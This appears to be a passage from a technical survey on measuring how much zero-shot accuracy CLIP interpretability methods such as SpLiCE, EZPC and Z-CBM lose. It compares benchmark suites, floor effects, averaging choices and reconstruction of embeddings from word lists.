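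ELEVATER also supplies dictionary definitions and GPT-3 descriptions for the classes, and adding such text improved CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on four datasets. Some interpretability methods use similar descriptions. If the original model gets only the class names, the gain from the descriptions may hide part of the accuracy lost to interpretability.

DataComp, which came a year later, is used to compare training sets. Each participant trains the same CLIP architecture with the same code on different data, and the suite scores the resulting models. Gadre and colleagues describe the suite as 22 datasets from CLIP's collection, six tests of generalisation from ImageNet, 13 tasks from VTAB, three from WILDS (a collection of tests for distribution shift) and three on matching images with text. It also includes two sets of household-object photographs. The total is 38 tasks rather than 49 because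 11 of the VTAB tasks are already in the CLIP group.

| Origin | Tasks | Already in the CLIP group | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's collection | 22 | – | 22 |
| Generalisation from ImageNet | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| VTAB | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| WILDS | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DollarStreet and GeoDE | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Matching images with text | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 49 | 11 | 38 |

VTAB adds only SVHN, a set of house-number images, and a test of distance in computer-generated scenes. Gadre and colleagues left out six VTAB tasks, including five of the eight structured ones. The six ImageNet tests are the five variants described earlier and ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A. WILDS contributes camera-trap photos of animals, tissue slides and satellite images.

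Thirty-five of the 38 tasks are classification. Nine of these use object categories from ImageNet: ImageNet itself, the six related tests, DollarStreet and GeoDE. An interpretability method fitted to ImageNet's classes therefore has an advantage on almost a quarter of the suite.

The overall score is a plain mean of results measured with different metrics. Most classification tasks use accuracy. Four use mean per-class accuracy, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The camera-trap task uses an F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications. GeoDE and one satellite task use accuracy in the worst-scoring region. DollarStreet uses top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the top five, for the worst-scoring income group. These are sensible ways to score a model, but keeping a given share of an F1 score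 is not the same as keeping that share of accuracy. A researcher who wants to compare losses across tasks should also compute plain accuracy from the same predictions.

A dataset with the same name can differ between suites. The aerial dataset RESISC45 has 25,200 test images in ELEVATER and 6,300 in DataComp. For PASCAL VOC 2007, ELEVATER uses average precision on 4,952 images and DataComp uses accuracy on 14,976. The scores for the original model and its interpretable version should therefore always come from the same suite.

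### UniBench and MIEB

*UniBench*, from Meta, is larger and classifies abilities more finely. Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues (2024) ran 59 models on its 53 benchmarks, which they sorted into seven types: object recognition, non-natural images, robustness, reasoning, relations, texture and corruption. Forty-seven of the benchmarks are zero-shot classification tasks. The other six test relations, for example by asking the model to choose between "the brown horse and the orange cat" and the same caption with the colours swapped.

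Xiao, Chung and colleagues evaluated 50 models on the Massive Image Embedding Benchmark (MIEB, ICCV 2025), which has 130 tasks in 38 languages. Only 23 of the tasks are zero-shot classification, scored by accuracy. The others include image search, clustering, reading text in images and answering questions about documents. These could show whether a reconstructed embedding is still useful for anything besides classification.

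Both suites have public code that accepts new models. In UniBench, the user writes one function that returns image embeddings and another that returns text embeddings. A method that replaces embeddings is easy to test this way, because the image function can return the reconstructed embedding.

| Suite | Built to compare | Tasks | Overall score | Size or running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's collection | Zero-shot CLIP with trained classifiers | 27 classification | Mean over datasets | No longer fully available |
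| VTAB | Networks after brief training | 19 classification | Mean over tasks | 3 hours on a P100, including training |
| ELEVATER | CLIP-like models, with and without training | 20 classification, 35 object detection | Mean over datasets | 193,000 images for classification |
| DataComp | Training sets for CLIP | 35 classification, 3 others | Mean over tasks, with mixed metrics | About 730,000 test items |
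| UniBench | Abilities of different models | 47 classification, 6 relational | Mean of seven type averages | 6 million images, over 2 hours on an A100 |
| MIEB | Embeddings for many uses | 23 zero-shot classification, 107 others | Mean of category averages | 16.6 hours on an H100 for a small CLIP model |

Broad test suites run quickly enough that saving time is rarely a good reason to test on ImageNet alone. UniBench's figures imply roughly 800 images per second. At that rate, DataComp would take about a quarter of an hour and ELEVATER about four minutes, though larger models and slow disks would lengthen both. If an interpretability method changes only the final embedding, a researcher can compute the original embeddings once and use them to test both the original and modified models, but a method that changes an inner layer needs a second pass through the encoder.

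Recent papers still rely on the older collections. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (2025) describes tests run with CLIP_benchmark, a code package from LAION. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) calls a 2022 CLIP benchmark the standard suite, and *MLLMCLIP* (2026) reports zero-shot classification on 13 datasets.

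A newer suite, *DatBench* (2026), covers 33 datasets and nine abilities, but it is for vision-language models more generally and includes question answering. Its developers found that up to 70% of the questions in some evaluations can be answered without the image, and up to 42% of the examples in certain datasets are mislabelled or ambiguous. They also offer a faster subset, chosen for how well it distinguishes between models.

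### Would a five-minute subset detect the damage?

UniBench has a short version that runs in five minutes on one A100 with a small CLIP model. For each type of benchmark, Al-Tahan and colleagues kept the one whose scores across their 59 models correlated most strongly with those on the others. For reasoning, they list two benchmarks, one for counting and one for spatial tasks.

| Type | Benchmarks | Kept for the short version | Correlation |
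|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 23 | ImageNet-1k | 0.82 |
| Non-natural images | 6 | RESISC45 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 6 | ImageNet-V2 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning | 10 | CountBench and dSprites position | 0.76 and 0.29 |
| Relations | 6 | Visual Genome attribution | 0.57 |
| Texture | 1 | DTD | 1 |
| Corruption | 1 | ImageNet-C | 1 |

The last two correlations are 1 because each type has only one member. Some of the others are weak even for comparing models. For example, a correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation.

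The larger problem for detecting damage is that all these correlations, like ImageNet's with the DataComp average, describe differences between models. In the short version, ImageNet stands in for tests on traffic signs, handwritten digits, car models, aircraft and flowers, so a loss confined to any of these could go unnoticed.

For the FARE retraining described earlier, UniBench's short version would have shown the loss on ImageNet but missed the improvement on Stanford Cars. It might well have detected the larger loss on EuroSAT, because it includes RESISC45, which also consists of images taken from above. But RESISC45 also has to represent tissue slides and retinal scans, and it seems a poor guide to those.

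MIEB-lite, a selection of 51 MIEB tasks, has the same limitation. Xiao and colleagues removed tasks whose scores correlated with those on many other tasks, grouped the tasks by their patterns of correlation, chose from the groups and left out some very large tasks. This cut the running time for a small CLIP model from 16.6 hours to 4.5. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between average scores on MIEB and MIEB-lite was 0.992. But MIEB-lite keeps only seven of the 23 zero-shot classification tasks, and altering a model may affect its scores on two tasks differently, even if one of those tasks was redundant for ranking unaltered models.

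Zhai and colleagues searched VTAB for sets of five tasks that reproduced the full ranking. They found several different sets that worked well, but cautioned that these might work less well for other models.

Choosing a subset to detect damage would require different data. For an altered version *m* and a dataset *d*, the loss is

$$L_{m,d} = A_{\text{original},d} - A_{m,d}$$

A good subset would contain the datasets whose accuracy drops best predict the drops on the rest, across many interpretability methods. Choosing it would first require running the full suite on models altered by each of those methods. Until someone does that, a short version is useful for rejecting a method early. A large drop on it is good evidence of damage, but the absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that the method is safe.

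### Tasks on which the original model is guessing

Some tasks cannot reveal damage because of a floor effect, in which the original model's accuracy is so close to chance that it has little room to fall.

Take a task with ten classes of equal size, where guessing gives 10%. Suppose that an interpretability method destroys all the information relevant to the task, so that the altered model guesses. Its retained accuracy is then about

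$$\frac{\text{chance}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

which can be very high:

| Original accuracy | Accuracy after total loss | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 11% | 10% | 91% |

In the last row, the method has lost all the accuracy above chance, yet it appears to have kept 91% of the original accuracy. The chance-corrected ratio would be 0%, but that ratio is unreliable this close to chance, so it is better to conclude that the task cannot measure the loss.

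This problem affects a large part of the suites. Al-Tahan and colleagues report average scores for each ability, and the accuracy expected from guessing can be calculated from the number of classes in each benchmark.

| Ability in UniBench | Benchmarks | Average chance accuracy | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose detection | 2 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Depth estimation | 2 | 20.8% | 20.4% |
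| Spatial understanding | 4 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Counting | 2 | 11.3% | 31.4% |
| Character recognition | 4 | 20.0% | 54.8% |

The models perform at chance on the first three abilities. These eight benchmarks make up most of UniBench's reasoning type, and only the two counting tasks show clear ability. If a method reduced a model with these average scores to chance on both counting tasks, its reasoning average would fall from about 14.8% to 10.8%. The model would retain 73% of its accuracy even though it no longer performed better than chance.

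Gadre and colleagues found the same problem in DataComp. All their models were close to chance on five tasks: counting objects and judging distance in computer-generated scenes, estimating the distance to a vehicle from road photographs, and two tests for tumours in tissue slides. These five include all three structured tasks that DataComp takes from VTAB. Gadre and colleagues found that averaging over only the other 33 tasks did not substantially change their conclusions, and they kept all 38. That is reasonable when comparing models, because tasks on which every model is close to chance add almost the same amount to every score.

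Scores near chance are a bigger problem on small datasets. The road-distance task, KITTI, has four classes and 711 test images. At 25% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points, so two models that both guess could easily score 27% and 23%. If the original model scored 27%, retained accuracy would be 85%. With the scores reversed, it would be 117%. KITTI is also one of the 13 datasets in *MLLMCLIP*, where it has a larger weight than in DataComp.

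Whether accuracy on a task is near chance depends on the model. In UniBench's character-recognition group, which includes handwritten digits, house numbers and printed text, the weakest model averaged 20.5%, where guessing would give 20%, and the strongest averaged 74.3%. The group can therefore be used to measure damage to the strongest model but not the weakest.

A simple two-layer network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, reaches 99% accuracy, but none of the 59 models came close to that zero-shot. To check whether the models merely confused similar digits, Al-Tahan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right digit was among the top five. Accuracy still barely reached 90%, although guessing gives 50% under that rule. They also found between 100,000 and 1.8 million captions for each number word in LAION-400M, a large public training set, so a simple shortage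 of examples is an unlikely explanation.

Prompts made some difference. The models did best on MNIST with the words "zero" to "nine" in detailed sentences about handwritten digits, and worst with numerals in the same sentences. A low score may partly reflect badly chosen class names, so researchers should check these before dropping a task. They should decide whether to drop it using only the original model's scores, before testing the interpretable version. Otherwise they may be tempted to discard the tasks on which the method did badly.

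### One collapse among 38 tasks

An average can also hide a loss on a task that the original model does well. Suppose that CLIP averages 60% on 38 tasks. Interpretability method A loses one point on 37 of them, but on the other, a ten-class satellite dataset, it falls from 49% to 10%, which is chance. Method B loses two points on every task. Both lose 76 points in total (37 × 1 + 39 for A, 38 × 2 for B), so both average 58%.

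Suppose also that three of the tasks use satellite images, and that the original model's lowest score on any task is 20%.

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (original: 60%) | 58% | 58% |
| Retained share of the average | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Lowest retained accuracy on any task | 20% | 90% |
| Average loss on the three satellite tasks | 13.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Average loss on the other 35 tasks | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |

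Method A is the better choice for classifying holiday photographs and method B is certainly the better choice for mapping farmland, but the average doesn't show which method suits either task.

The lowest retained accuracy shows the collapse immediately, but it is sensitive to noise. If a method did no damage and the measured difference on each of 38 independent tasks had a standard error of one point, the largest apparent drop would still average about two points. The lowest value also tends to come from a small dataset or one where accuracy is near chance. It therefore needs a confidence interval and should cover only tasks on which the original model is clearly better than chance.

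Reporting by domain gives steadier scores because each one averages several datasets of the same kind. It also shows where accuracy was lost, which in the example is a 13.7-point drop on satellite images, although a reader would need the individual scores to see that nearly all of it comes from one dataset. The domains must be fairly narrow. UniBench's object-recognition type has 23 benchmarks, so a 39-point drop on car models alone would lower its average by only 1.7 points.

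The weighting of an overall score also matters. UniBench's overall score is the mean of its seven type averages, and the texture type contains only one dataset. A 39-point drop on textures would therefore lower the overall score by 5.6 points, while the same drop on cars would lower it by 0.24. In MIEB, zero-shot classification is one of ten components in the full multilingual average. If accuracy on all 23 zero-shot classification tasks fell by ten points and nothing else changed, the overall score would fall by one point.

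A model can score higher than another on MIEB overall and still be much worse at zero-shot classification. E5-V, an embedding model built on a large language model that also accepts images, scores 58.2 overall against 57.1 for the best SigLIP model, but only 50.0 on zero-shot classification against SigLIP's 70.8. It makes up the difference mainly on tasks involving documents, text in images and languages other than English.

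Zhai and colleagues compared the model rankings produced by the plain mean on VTAB with those produced by seven alternatives, including the geometric mean and the average rank. The rank correlation with the plain mean was always above 0.87, so they kept the plain mean as the simplest method. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that the ranking of 32 models on the same 19 tasks changed with which groups of tasks were averaged. The choice of tasks can therefore affect rankings even when the averaging formula makes little difference. Both results concern the order of different models, so they don't show that the mean is good at detecting a collapse on one task.

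Researchers who report retained accuracy must also choose whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% on one task and from 20% to 15% on another. Dividing the average accuracies gives 50/55, or 91%. Averaging the two retained accuracies, 94% and 75%, gives 85%. The second method gives more weight to tasks with low original accuracy, where the floor effect is also strongest. Researchers should state which method they use and list the original and altered accuracies for every dataset, so that readers can recalculate the summary for the images they care about.

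## SpLiCE: describing embeddings with common words

SpLiCE rewrites a CLIP image embedding as a short weighted list of common words, then builds a new embedding from that list. It needs no labelled concepts and no training, and several later methods use it as a baseline. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, published at NeurIPS in 2024, reports zero-shot results for three datasets in the main text and four more in the appendix, which is fewer datasets than DataComp or UniBench uses. Surprisingly, the new embeddings still classified images well even though they were poor copies of the originals.

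### The vocabulary and the gap between images and texts

Bhalla and colleagues took their concept vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, after filtering out sexual and other unsuitable material. They kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases. The phrases cover things that no single word describes, such as "butter chicken". Each image's explanation uses only a handful of the 15,000 entries, which keeps it readable, and the same list serves for every task.

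CLIP places image and text embeddings in separate regions, so SpLiCE can't match an image embedding just by adding up the text embeddings of these entries. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named this separation the modality gap. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, and across 5,000 captioned photographs the average image embedding was 0.82 from the average text embedding. Embeddings of each kind are also tightly bunched. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts, whereas random directions would average about zero.

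Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues found that two untrained encoders already produce separate clusters, and argue that contrastive training then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation in which a gap appeared without this initial separation, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) includes other possible causes, such as too little training and mismatched image-text pairs.

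The gap is an obstacle for SpLiCE because SpLiCE allows no negative weights. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) defines a concept cone as the set of all non-negative combinations of the concept vectors. If the word vectors all point in similar directions, their cone is narrow, and SpLiCE cannot reproduce an image embedding that lies outside it.

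SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from each image's embedding and the average vocabulary embedding from each word's embedding. The image average comes from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. On MSCOCO, the similarity between two images or between two captions averaged about 0.3 before this centring and about zero after it.

### From an embedding to a word list and back

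Write *v* for the image embedding, *g<sub>j</sub>* for the text embedding of vocabulary entry *j*, *μ*<sub>img</sub> and *μ*<sub>con</sub> for the two averages, and *σ* for scaling a vector to length 1. The centred vectors are

$$z = \sigma(v - \mu_{\text{img}}), \qquad c_j = \sigma(g_j - \mu_{\text{con}})$$

Ideally, SpLiCE would find the smallest set of entries whose weighted sum has a cosine similarity to *z* above some threshold. Trying every combination of 15,000 entries is impossible, so it solves an easier problem, known as lasso regression:

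$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \Big\| \sum_j w_j c_j - z \Big\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge on the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so a larger *λ* gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues aimed for 5 to 20 active concepts per image. To get back to an embedding that CLIP can use, SpLiCE scales the weighted sum to length 1, adds the image average and scales again:

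$$\hat{v} = \sigma\Big(\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j c_j\Big) + \mu_{\text{img}}\Big)$$

SpLiCE doesn't allow negative weights because people find "minus dog" hard to interpret. A negative weight also wouldn't represent a word's opposite, because CLIP doesn't embed opposites in opposite directions, which would give them a cosine similarity of −1. The average similarity was 0.14 for 71 pairs of antonyms after centring, and 0.61 for words paired with the same word after "not".

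In a small example, a drone photograph of a horse on a beach has the centred embedding *z* = (6/7, 3/7, 2/7). The vocabulary has three entries: "horse" (1, 0, 0), "beach" (0, 1, 0) and "cow" (0.8, −0.6, 0), and *λ* is 0.2.

"Horse" and "beach" are at right angles, so the weight of each is its similarity to the image minus *λ*. That gives 0.86 − 0.2 = 0.66 for "horse" and 0.43 − 0.2 = 0.23 for "beach". "Cow" is also similar to the image, at 0.43, but "horse" already accounts for most of what they share. Subtracting the two weighted words from *z* leaves (0.2, 0.2, 0.29), whose dot product with "cow" is 0.04. This is below *λ*, so giving "cow" any weight would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error, and its weight is therefore zero.

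The weighted sum is (0.66, 0.23, 0), which becomes (0.94, 0.33, 0) when scaled to length 1. Its cosine similarity to *z* is 0.95. If *λ* were 0.5, "beach" would also get a weight of zero.

In this example, the third number records whether the camera looked down from above. That number is zero for all three words, so the reconstruction loses the camera angle. The table compares the image with four texts, leaving out the image average for simplicity.

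| Text | Text embedding | Similarity to the original | Similarity to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a horse." | (1, 0, 0) | **0.86** | **0.94** |
| "A photo of a cow." | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| "A photo taken from above." | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | **0.86** | 0.76 |
| "A photo taken from the ground." | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.51 | 0.76 |

A test with animal names would find no damage here. A test of camera position would find that the model can now only guess.

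### Accuracy on seven datasets

Bhalla and colleagues used a small vision transformer (ViT-B/32) from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, with the single template "A photo of a {}". Their three main datasets were CIFAR-100, ImageNet and MIT States, which has photographs of objects in different conditions. On CIFAR-100 and MIT States, fewer than five concepts per image were enough to give accuracy similar to CLIP's. Accuracy on ImageNet fell further with so few concepts.

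The appendix gives exact figures for two other settings.

| Dataset | Concepts per image | CLIP | SpLiCE | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ten common objects | 20–35 | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| SUN397, scenes | 20–35 | 67% | 66% | 99% |
| Caltech-101, common objects | 20–35 | 90% | 86% | 96% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, common objects | 20–35 | 92% | 83% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 75.0% | 76.8% | 102% |
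| MIT States | 512 | 46.9% | 47.4% | 101% |
| ImageNet | 512 | 55.2% | 55.2% | 100% |

Bhalla and colleagues describe the losses in the first four rows as minor, which is fair for three of them. On PASCAL VOC, however, the error rate roughly doubled, from 8% to 17%. They also list the 83% accuracy that CLIP's developers had published for this dataset, and comparing SpLiCE with that figure would have shown no loss.

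A list of 512 words is no use as an explanation, so the last three rows are a check on the method and not a practical setting. Still, the gain of 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 is odd, because a perfect copy would score exactly what CLIP scores. The centring may be part of the reason. Even when the words reproduce *z* perfectly, SpLiCE returns *σ*(*z* + *μ*<sub>img</sub>), which isn't the original *v*. If two images have an average similarity of 0.3, the length of *v* − *μ*<sub>img</sub> is typically about √(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.84, and scaling it to 1 enlarges it about 1.2 times. The result points in the direction of

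$$1.2\,v - 0.2\,\mu_{\text{img}}$$

so the score of class *k* changes by −0.2 *μ*<sub>img</sub> · *t<sub>k</sub>*, apart from a common scale factor. This shift is the same for every image but differs between classes, so it favours some class names over others before any word has entered the calculation.

Such shifts can affect accuracy considerably. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other in steps and tested zero-shot accuracy on ten datasets. As the gap shrank, accuracy first rose, then fell as predictions became concentrated in a few classes. A bias calculated for each class from only the gap's direction and the class text predicted which classes gained predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. Liang and colleagues had earlier found that even widening the gap can improve accuracy on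 some tasks, and *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap does not have the same effect on every task.

SpLiCE adds the image average back, so its shift is much milder than the strongest ones in that experiment. But an evaluation could easily separate the effect of the shift from that of the word list by adding a third model that centres the embedding, rescales it and adds the average back without using any words. The difference in accuracy between this model and SpLiCE would be the accuracy lost by using the word list.

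SpLiCE did less well at retrieval, where the model has to find the image for a caption or the caption for an image. On sets of 1,024 MSCOCO images, recall (how often the right match is among the top results) fell by about 15% even with around 50 concepts per image, more than most people would want to read. Peirone and colleagues later measured a larger loss on Flickr30k, another captioned photo set, where the right caption came first for 36% of images with SpLiCE and 67% with CLIP. Captions in the same collection can differ in small details, so retrieval probably depends on more of the embedding than choosing between "camel" and "kangaroo" does.

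Bhalla and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's embeddings and tested them on SpLiCE's. On MIT States, the classifiers scored 88.3% both with the original embeddings and with SpLiCE's at four concepts per image. Four words probably don't capture everything in the embedding about an object's condition, so this test may be too insensitive to detect a loss.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the words fit the image, so participants in a user study rated explanations of twenty ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly. They found SpLiCE's top six concepts more relevant to the image and more informative than those of two earlier methods.

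### Poor copies that classify well

To test how much the choice of words matters, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the vocabulary with three alternatives. One was a set of random directions. The other two were dictionaries learned from MSCOCO's images or captions to reconstruct the embeddings as closely as possible.

As expected, the learned image dictionary gave the most faithful copies. SpLiCE's copies were about as far from the originals as the random dictionary's, but SpLiCE clearly beat all three alternatives in zero-shot classification when descriptions were short enough to read. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, halving a 10,000-word vocabulary lowered accuracy but left cosine similarity unchanged, so cosine similarity would not have shown which vocabulary was more accurate.

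The explanation that Bhalla and colleagues offer is that SpLiCE keeps the semantic content of an embedding and loses the rest. By semantic content they mean what a single English word can describe, and their examples of the rest include lighting and camera orientation. This fits the results, but it sits awkwardly with their own theory. They prove that an image embedding is exactly a short non-negative sum of word embeddings if four conditions hold:

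- an image contains few concepts;
- CLIP ignores everything non-semantic and combines concepts by addition;
- an image and a text with the same content have the same embedding;
- each concept corresponds to one word.

If these conditions held, the copies would be perfect. The copies are poor, so at least one condition fails. If the missing part is lighting and camera angle, then CLIP doesn't ignore such things.

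SpLiCE may also score well because its dictionary resembles the class texts. Zero-shot accuracy depends only on the directions that separate one class text from another. SpLiCE builds its copies from text embeddings of common words, and the class texts are also text embeddings, mostly of common words, so the copies are probably most accurate along those directions. A random dictionary lacks this advantage, and a dictionary learned from images mainly captures whatever varies most between images. If so, high accuracy shows only that SpLiCE keeps what short English labels can distinguish, which may be much less than the meaning of the picture.

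The two accounts differ on content that is clearly meaningful but hard to describe with a list of common words, so textures would be a good test. SpLiCE's descriptions consist overwhelmingly of nouns, with few adjectives or verbs. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the nouns imply the missing information, as "lemon" implies both "yellow" and "fruit". A striped texture is harder to describe this way, because the surface could be a shirt, a zebra or a deckchair. If SpLiCE preserved accuracy on a texture dataset, that would support their suggestion.

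Satellite images would test the centring as well as the vocabulary. When Bhalla and colleagues expressed the average image embedding in words, they got terms such as "flickr", "posed" and "closeup", and concluded that subtracting it removes little except the fact that the input is a photograph. This is plausible for holiday photos, but SpLiCE also adds that average back to every image, and a satellite image of farmland is neither posed nor a close-up. The words chosen for the satellite image must therefore correct for the average as well as describe the scene, and five words may be too few to do both.

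Zero-shot tests of camera angle or position would not help, even though camera orientation appears directly in the explanation, because the original models perform at chance on them. Relations between objects are hard to test for a similar reason. A list with weights on "brown", "horse", "orange" and "cat" doesn't show which animal is brown. But if the claim in the title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) is right, CLIP's image embeddings do contain this information, and comparing them with texts doesn't reveal it. SpLiCE could then destroy it without affecting zero-shot accuracy. Detecting such a loss would require tests that compare images with images, such as MIEB's image-search and clustering tasks, or classifiers trained on the embeddings.

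Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, take the opposite view of the missing part and argue that losing it harms tasks such as zero-shot classification. They prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error of any method with a fixed vocabulary. If *δ* measures how far combinations of the vocabulary's vectors fall short of the true concepts, and *s* is the smallest singular value of the matrix that records how strongly each image expresses each concept, the total error is at least

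$$s \cdot \delta$$

The proof is sound but probably has little bearing on SpLiCE. It allows any number of words and any weights, including negative ones. Thousands of word vectors in a 512-dimensional space almost certainly span the whole space. If so, they can be combined to reproduce any concept exactly, which makes both *δ* and the bound zero. SpLiCE's losses must then come from its restriction to few words and non-negative weights. The full recovery of accuracy at 512 concepts is consistent with this explanation.

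Zhao and colleagues learned a set of concepts from the image embeddings, and on ImageNet their reconstructions had a much higher cosine similarity to the originals than SpLiCE's. But closer reconstructions don't guarantee better classification in their method either. With 50 of these concepts, zero-shot accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.1% on the celebrity portraits of CelebA and from 6.2% to 3.8% on camera-trap photographs, although CLIP could hardly do the camera-trap task to begin with. On a dataset of land birds and waterbirds, accuracy rose slightly, from 84.8% to 85.5%.

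### Species names and the ImageNet result

Bhalla and colleagues attribute SpLiCE's weaker result on ImageNet to the dataset's many animal classes, such as "Boston bull", a breed of dog. A few common words can describe a small black-and-white dog, but that description fits several of ImageNet's dog classes. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary, accuracy rose considerably.

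With 512 concepts, SpLiCE matched CLIP's 55.2% on ImageNet, apparently without the class names in its vocabulary. If so, ordinary words can distinguish two terrier breeds, but only in combinations far too long to read. With the class names added, a short list is enough to distinguish them.

There is a good case for this repair, because a description of a Boston bull is worse if it leaves out the name of the breed. CLIP has learned many such names, so a vocabulary without them understates what the embedding contains. Without names, the description may also rely on the surroundings. For ImageNet's two elephant classes, SpLiCE's concepts included "jungle", "kerala" and "africa", which would poorly describe an elephant in a zoo.

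The case against including the class names is that the vocabulary then contains the answers. If *λ* is raised until only one concept is left, that concept is always the entry most similar to the centred image. If the vocabulary includes every class name and no other word is closer to the image, SpLiCE is just doing zero-shot classification and reporting the predicted class. Retained accuracy will be high almost by construction, and when CLIP chooses "Boston bull", the explanation will only repeat the class name.

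But this objection applies to the other datasets too. CIFAR-100 has classes such as "camel" and "kangaroo", and words this common are very probably among the 10,000 most frequent in LAION's captions. SpLiCE could therefore name most of the classes directly, which may be why fewer than five concepts were enough. Of the three main tests, only ImageNet without the added names often required SpLiCE to describe things it could not name, and SpLiCE lost the most accuracy on that test.

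The repair is fair if the aim is a readable classifier for a known set of classes, and the result should be described that way. It doesn't show that 15,000 common words and phrases are enough for any task. To support that claim, the vocabulary has to stay fixed across all the datasets, and any specialist names should come from a source unrelated to the test, such as a general list of animal species.

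A stricter test would add only half the class names to the vocabulary and keep all thousand classes as candidates. If the added names only fill gaps in the vocabulary, accuracy should rise for the named classes and stay about the same for the rest. If SpLiCE instead starts to describe unnamed breeds using the name of the nearest named breed, accuracy on the unnamed classes will fall, and the average over all thousand classes could hide the drop.

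## EZPC, Z-CBM and SpLiCE compared on five datasets

The 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, like ImageNet's dog breeds, are hard to tell apart using a few common words. When Ozdemir and colleagues tested SpLiCE on both datasets, it kept 57% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but only 15% on CUB. Their own method, EZPC, kept 91% on ImageNet and 98% on CUB, but it had help that SpLiCE did not, so the gap is hard to interpret.

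### How EZPC turns a class score into a sum

EZPC, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, learns a single matrix *A* with one column for each concept. Multiplying an embedding by *A* gives a list of concept activations. EZPC does this to both the image embedding *v* and the class text embedding *t<sub>k</sub>*, and the dot product of the two lists is the score for class *k*:

$$c_x = vA, \qquad c_k = t_k A, \qquad \text{score}_k = \sum_j c_{x,j}\, c_{k,j}$$

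Each term in the sum is the contribution of one concept. The following example has three invented concepts and two classes.

| Concept | Activation by the image | Activation by "blue jay" | Contribution | Activation by "cardinal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Crest on the head | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Metal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
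| Class score | | | **1.03** | | 0.45 |

When EZPC predicts a class such as "blue jay", it explains the prediction by listing the concepts that contributed most, usually the top ten. A concept's contribution depends on the class name as well as the image, so a concept can rank highly because it is associated with the class. For a photograph of the sea, the list included "a hammock", though the photograph didn't show one.

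Training starts from a matrix Φ, whose columns are CLIP's text embeddings of the concept phrases. It then adjusts *A* to reduce two losses. For *d*-dimensional embeddings, *m* concepts and a batch of *B* images, they are

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{dm}\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}-\Phi_{ij})^2, \qquad L_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{KL}\big(p_i^{\text{EZPC}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{CLIP}}\big)$$

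The matching loss keeps each column close to the phrase that names it. The reconstruction loss keeps EZPC's class probabilities close to CLIP's, using the KL divergence to measure how far apart the two distributions are. The total is *L*<sub>match</sub> + *λL*<sub>recon</sub>, so a larger *λ* puts more weight on reproducing CLIP's probabilities. Training needs images and class names but no labels, and it leaves CLIP unchanged.

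The phrases can't classify anything without this training. On a hundred ImageNet classes, split into 80 for training and 20 held out, the untrained matrix scored 1.3% on the training classes and 0% on the held-out ones. Assigning every image to the same one of the 80 training classes would give exactly this result, since 1/80 is 1.25%. This probably happens because the phrase embeddings all point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69, so the class whose text lies closest to their shared direction gets the highest score for almost any image. SpLiCE avoids this by subtracting the average embedding first.

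### How Z-CBM rebuilds an embedding

*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) describes Z-CBM, a method closer to SpLiCE. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts first and then predicts the class from them, which normally requires training on the task. Z-CBM avoids this training by using a bank of about five million noun phrases from image captions. For each image, it retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose text embeddings are most similar to the image embedding. It then weights them by lasso regression, as SpLiCE does, and classifies the image from the reconstructed embedding. Unlike SpLiCE, Z-CBM allows negative weights, which its explanations mark with "NOT". Its descriptions are also much longer. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose a penalty on the weights, *λ*, that left more than 10% of the retrieved phrases, or over 200 per image, active on a sample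 of ImageNet images.

### Results on the five datasets

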